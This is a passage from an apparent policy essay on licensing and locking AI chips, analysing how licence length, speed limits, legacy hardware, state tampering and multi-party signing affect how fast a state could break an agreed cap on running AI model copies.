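5. At zero it halts and looks for another licence. Without one, it refuses to compute.

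The scheme is "offline" because the chip never has to contact the authority. An owner could receive licences by email and carry them into a building with no internet connection. Chip makers already sell something similar. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites Intel On Demand, under which customers buy a licence to unlock certain chip functions.

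Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles. An H100 runs at roughly 1.7 billion cycles a second, so this would last about a week.

The meter counts use, not calendar days, so an unused licence never expires. An owner could save four one-week licences for each spare chip and then run the chips for four weeks after the authority stopped issuing more. Petrie suggests that, before sending new licences, the authority demand a signed report from each chip showing that it has used its old ones.

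### What a licence does to breakout

Suppose again that a state may run 10,000 copies and has chips for 100,000. It breaks the limit just after all its chips have received 30-day licences, and the authority notices at once and stops renewing them. The state can still start 90,000 extra copies within minutes and run them for up to 30 days, which adds up to 2.7 million copy-days of extra work. If the authority had never licensed the spare chips, the state could run no extra copies as long as the locks held.

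If the authority takes some time to notice, it may renew the licences once more before it stops:

longest run of the extra copies = time until renewals stop + length of one licence

The table applies this to the weapons-design project that takes a million copy-days. It assumes that the authority eventually refuses licences to all the state's chips, including those running permitted copies, and that the state has not saved up any licences.

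| Licence length | Renewals per chip per year | Share of project done if renewals stop at once | Share done if renewals stop after a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 365 | 10 percent | 80 percent |
| 7 days | 52 | 70 percent | all, on day 10 |
| 30 days | 12 | all, on day 10 | all, on day 10 |
| 30 days, spare chips never licensed | 12 | 30 percent | 37 percent |

A 30-day licence therefore fails to prevent this project, even with perfect detection. A seven-day licence may not prevent it either, because the state could first use its permitted copies to do the 30 percent of the work that the spare chips would not finish in time. That would take 30 days and break no rule. Even a one-day licence would not stop a cyberattack that needs only an hour, and only leaving the spare chips unlicensed would help against that.

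Many spare chips need licences, though, because they are doing other work. Petrie's design switches a chip on or off and does not distinguish training a model from running copies of one. Of the example firm's million chips, the authority could refuse licences without interrupting any work only for the 150,000 that are idle, without power or in storage. The other 850,000 could run 8.5 times the permitted number of copies until their licences ran out. To prevent that, the authority would also have to refuse licences for the chips the firm uses for research.

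If the state has chips for 100,000 copies but may run only 10,000, the authority should license a tenth of the chips for the whole month and leave the rest locked. Running 10,000 copies for 30 days does 300,000 copy-days of work. If the authority spread that allowance evenly over all the chips, each could run for three days a month, and the state could run all 100,000 copies at once for those three days.

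### How long should a licence last?

The authority would want short licences, because a violator that is refused renewal can keep running its chips until its current licence expires. The owner would want long ones, so that its chips keep running for longer if the authority cuts it off unfairly, or if a cyberattack or a staff strike stops the authority from issuing licences. A hospital that depends on an AI service could probably find another supplier in 30 days, but one-day licences would give it a day at most.

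The parties could negotiate different licence lengths for different chips. Suppose licences last 90 days for chips running permitted copies and one day for all others. A wrongful refusal to renew would then stop research the next day, but customers would still have service for three months while the parties settled the dispute. A real violator could run its extra copies for only a day.

Current hardware may not allow very short licences. To prevent old licences from being reused, a chip needs memory that its owner cannot rewrite, and Petrie guesses that existing chips have only tens or hundreds of spare bits of this memory. If each licence permanently uses up one bit, a chip with 100 spare bits and a working life of four years needs licences that last at least 15 days on average. Petrie's alternative is for the chip to generate a new random request each time it starts and for the authority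 to sign it. The chip then needs no permanent record, but its owner has to exchange messages with the authority each time.

Frequent renewals needn't be much work for chip owners. Petrie expects that they could automate most of the reporting and licence entry, and points out that large companies own most AI chips.

### Limits on computing speed

An owner can quickly use up any limit on total computation, as the example of the three-day burst shows. *Keep the Future Human* (2025), an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, proposes limiting operations per second as well as the total used in training. The per-second limit is closer to a cap on running copies than most proposed AI limits, which count only training computation. Those limits do not restrict copying, because running a finished model adds nothing to the training total.

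*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of the figures that regulatory proposals use: 10²⁰ operations per second for a cluster, and 10²⁵ operations in total for a training run. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16-bit precision, so a cluster would need about 100,000 H100s to reach the first figure, as many as the example firm uses for its permitted copies. At full speed, that cluster would reach the training total in 28 hours.

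A speed limit also deals with Hanson's problem of fast and slow minds. One session running at twice the normal speed uses about as much of the allowance as two at normal speed, so the owner gains little by running fewer copies faster.

The limit would have to cover all the chips an actor owns together. Copies of a model hardly need to communicate with each other, so an actor with ten separate clusters, each just under the limit, could run ten times as many copies as one cluster allows.

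Whether a speed limit slows a breakout depends on how it is enforced. If it is only a rule about how owners use their chips, a violator can ignore it and reach full speed in minutes. O'Gara and colleagues describe chips that slow down when they have no valid licence. If the spare chips ran at a tenth of their normal speed, 90,000 extra copies would do the work of 9,000, and the state's total output would nearly double instead of rising tenfold.

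Slowing only the arithmetic might achieve much less than this, because a chip running a model uses only a fraction of its peak arithmetic speed. A limit set at a tenth of the peak would barely slow a chip that was using 10 percent. O'Gara and colleagues list other quantities a chip could meter, including energy, data moved to and from memory, and data exchanged with other chips. Memory traffic would probably be the most useful one for limiting copies, because each loaded copy has to keep fetching its weights.

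Some proposed hardware limits deliberately do not restrict copying. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) discusses groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside the group and very slow ones to the outside. Such a group could not take part efficiently in a large training run but could still run models normally. It could hold eight copies of the trillion-weight model, so a million chips divided this way could still run all 62,500 copies.

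### What exists in 2026

In 2024 Petrie estimated that developers could build a firmware-only proof of concept in three months and a more robust version in six, and that owners could be using it within a year. A more secure version built into new chips would take two to four years. These estimates start from when a chip maker begins work, which American law doesn't yet require. According to Nvidia's public documents, the H100 already checks that its firmware is genuine and blocks a return to older versions, two of the features the design needs.

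Tracking chips is further along than locking them. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration on H100s, in which servers at known locations estimated a chip's distance from how quickly it answered a signal. In late November 2026, Nvidia announced it would require some overseas cloud companies to use Fleet Intelligence, its software for checking which chips a customer has and where they are. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

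The main American bill, the Chip Security Act, is also about location. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2025 to stop smugglers from taking advanced chips to China. In March 2026 a House committee voted 42 to 0 for a version that required neither location-tracking technology nor remote shutdown, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). By early December congressional leaders had cleared it for the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

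The Chip Security Act would do little to slow a breakout. The authorities would learn where exported chips were but could not turn them off, and chips that stay in the United States would not be covered. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the draft prohibits features that could disable a chip without due process and postpones stronger measures, such as slowing chips down, until after a feasibility study. According to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, the Senate version allows one year for a study of further security methods, then up to two years before chips would need them. If the Act becomes law on those terms at the end of 2026, new requirements might not apply until the end of 2029.

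Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former chip designer, told Reuters in 2025 that he wanted rules to stop chips from starting up unless they had a licence under export controls. Reuters described this as technically harder than tracking chips. Foster now plans a bill for 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026).

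Chip makers have resisted even tracking. A former congressional staff member said Nvidia was considered the Act's biggest opponent, according to *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China's access*, a Reuters report republished by The Straits Times. The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, wrote in March 2026 that the Act's requirements were untested and might not be feasible. Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them, but they put nothing in writing and Nvidia has not confirmed his account. Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence abroad makes the technical objection to tracking look weak, but it is little evidence of whether a lock would work.

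China has objected too. Parameter, a financial news site, reports that Beijing warned Nvidia against adding security vulnerabilities to its chips, and that officials stopped Chinese technology companies from buying Nvidia hardware after security reviews. Since Beijing distrusts chips that signal their location, it would presumably object far more to chips that need a licence controlled by Washington to run.

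### Chips that are already in use

Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and all of them would still run without a licence under a rule that covered only new chips. If they were all H100s, they could load 1.25 million copies of the trillion-weight model.

A firmware update could reach some of these chips. Petrie suggests that governments require it by law, or make it a condition of buying more chips or keeping a warranty. Updated chips could send a signed report to prove that they can no longer run the old firmware. But a state planning a breakout has strong reason to refuse the update, and smuggled chips have no warranty. Baker, Kulp and colleagues warn in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that owners may have to replace insecure chips.

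Another option is to attach a separate secure device to an existing chip. Scher and Thiergart describe a device that controls which other chips the existing chip can exchange data with, inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. In 2024 they thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to chips already in use. A copy of the trillion-weight model has to be spread over 16 H100s, so blocking the connections between them would stop it from running, but a model small enough for a single chip would still run.

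An agreement would have to keep the old chips in monitored facilities, as MIRI's draft does, until their owners had updated or replaced them. This problem shrinks as the old chips wear out.

### A state that holds the chips

A violator would keep the licensed chips in its own building, so it could try to tamper with them. Petrie concedes that a firmware-only version of the licence is vulnerable to physical attack, but thinks such attacks might need expensive equipment and would be hard to carry out reliably on thousands of chips.

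Breakout time depends more on how many chips a state can unlock each day than on whether it can unlock one. If specialists had to unlock each chip by hand, at 1,000 a day, unlocking 900,000 would take about two and a half years, and the first day's chips would run only 62 extra copies. If they found a weakness that let them unlock every chip with software, the whole stock could be running the same day.

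O'Gara and colleagues distinguish attackers who want to avoid being caught from those who spend heavily and don't care whether they are caught. A state that has openly left an agreement belongs to the second group, so seals that reveal tampering no longer deter it. It could also have secretly practised breaking the locks on a few chips beforehand, so the authority would never know exactly how long the locks would delay the state. Its estimate might range from a day to years.

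Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around both built-in features and attached devices until researchers make substantial progress on security. They recommend that independent teams try to break the designs first. Petrie suggests paying outside researchers to report flaws.

Even an imperfect lock adds to other measures. If spare chips are both switched off and unlicensed, a state that expels the inspectors has to defeat the locks as well as restore the power. Like switching chips off, licensing them should work much better against a firm than against a state.

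### Who can switch off whom

Whoever issues the licences can threaten to withhold them over matters unrelated to AI, such as a trade dispute. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. O'Gara and colleagues also mention licences that several parties issue together.

With licences, however, requiring more approvals can make a cut-off easier. Chips stop by default, so what needs approval is the renewal. If there are *n* licensing authorities and a renewal needs *k* signatures, then:

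refusals needed to cut an owner off = n − k + 1

Suppose the United States and China are the only two authorities that can sign licence renewals. If both must sign, either country can shut down the other's chips by refusing. If one signature is enough, a country that breaks the agreement can renew its own licences. Adding a neutral third authority and requiring any two signatures avoids both problems, because neither country alone could block the other's renewals or approve its own. However, the third authority would then decide every serious dispute, and both countries would have good reason to put pressure on it.

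The parties could also accept the mutual threat. If each state had to sign the other's licences, a state that refused without good cause could expect a refusal in return, and both states' chips would stop running when their current licences ran out. This works less well when one state has more chips, because that state has more to lose.

A state that fears being cut off can also buy or build chips without locks. China already has a domestic supplier in Huawei, and other countries might pay more for slower chips that nobody else could disable. If many did, the agreement would create a market for chips outside its control, so licensing would have to cover every major chip maker, not only Nvidia.
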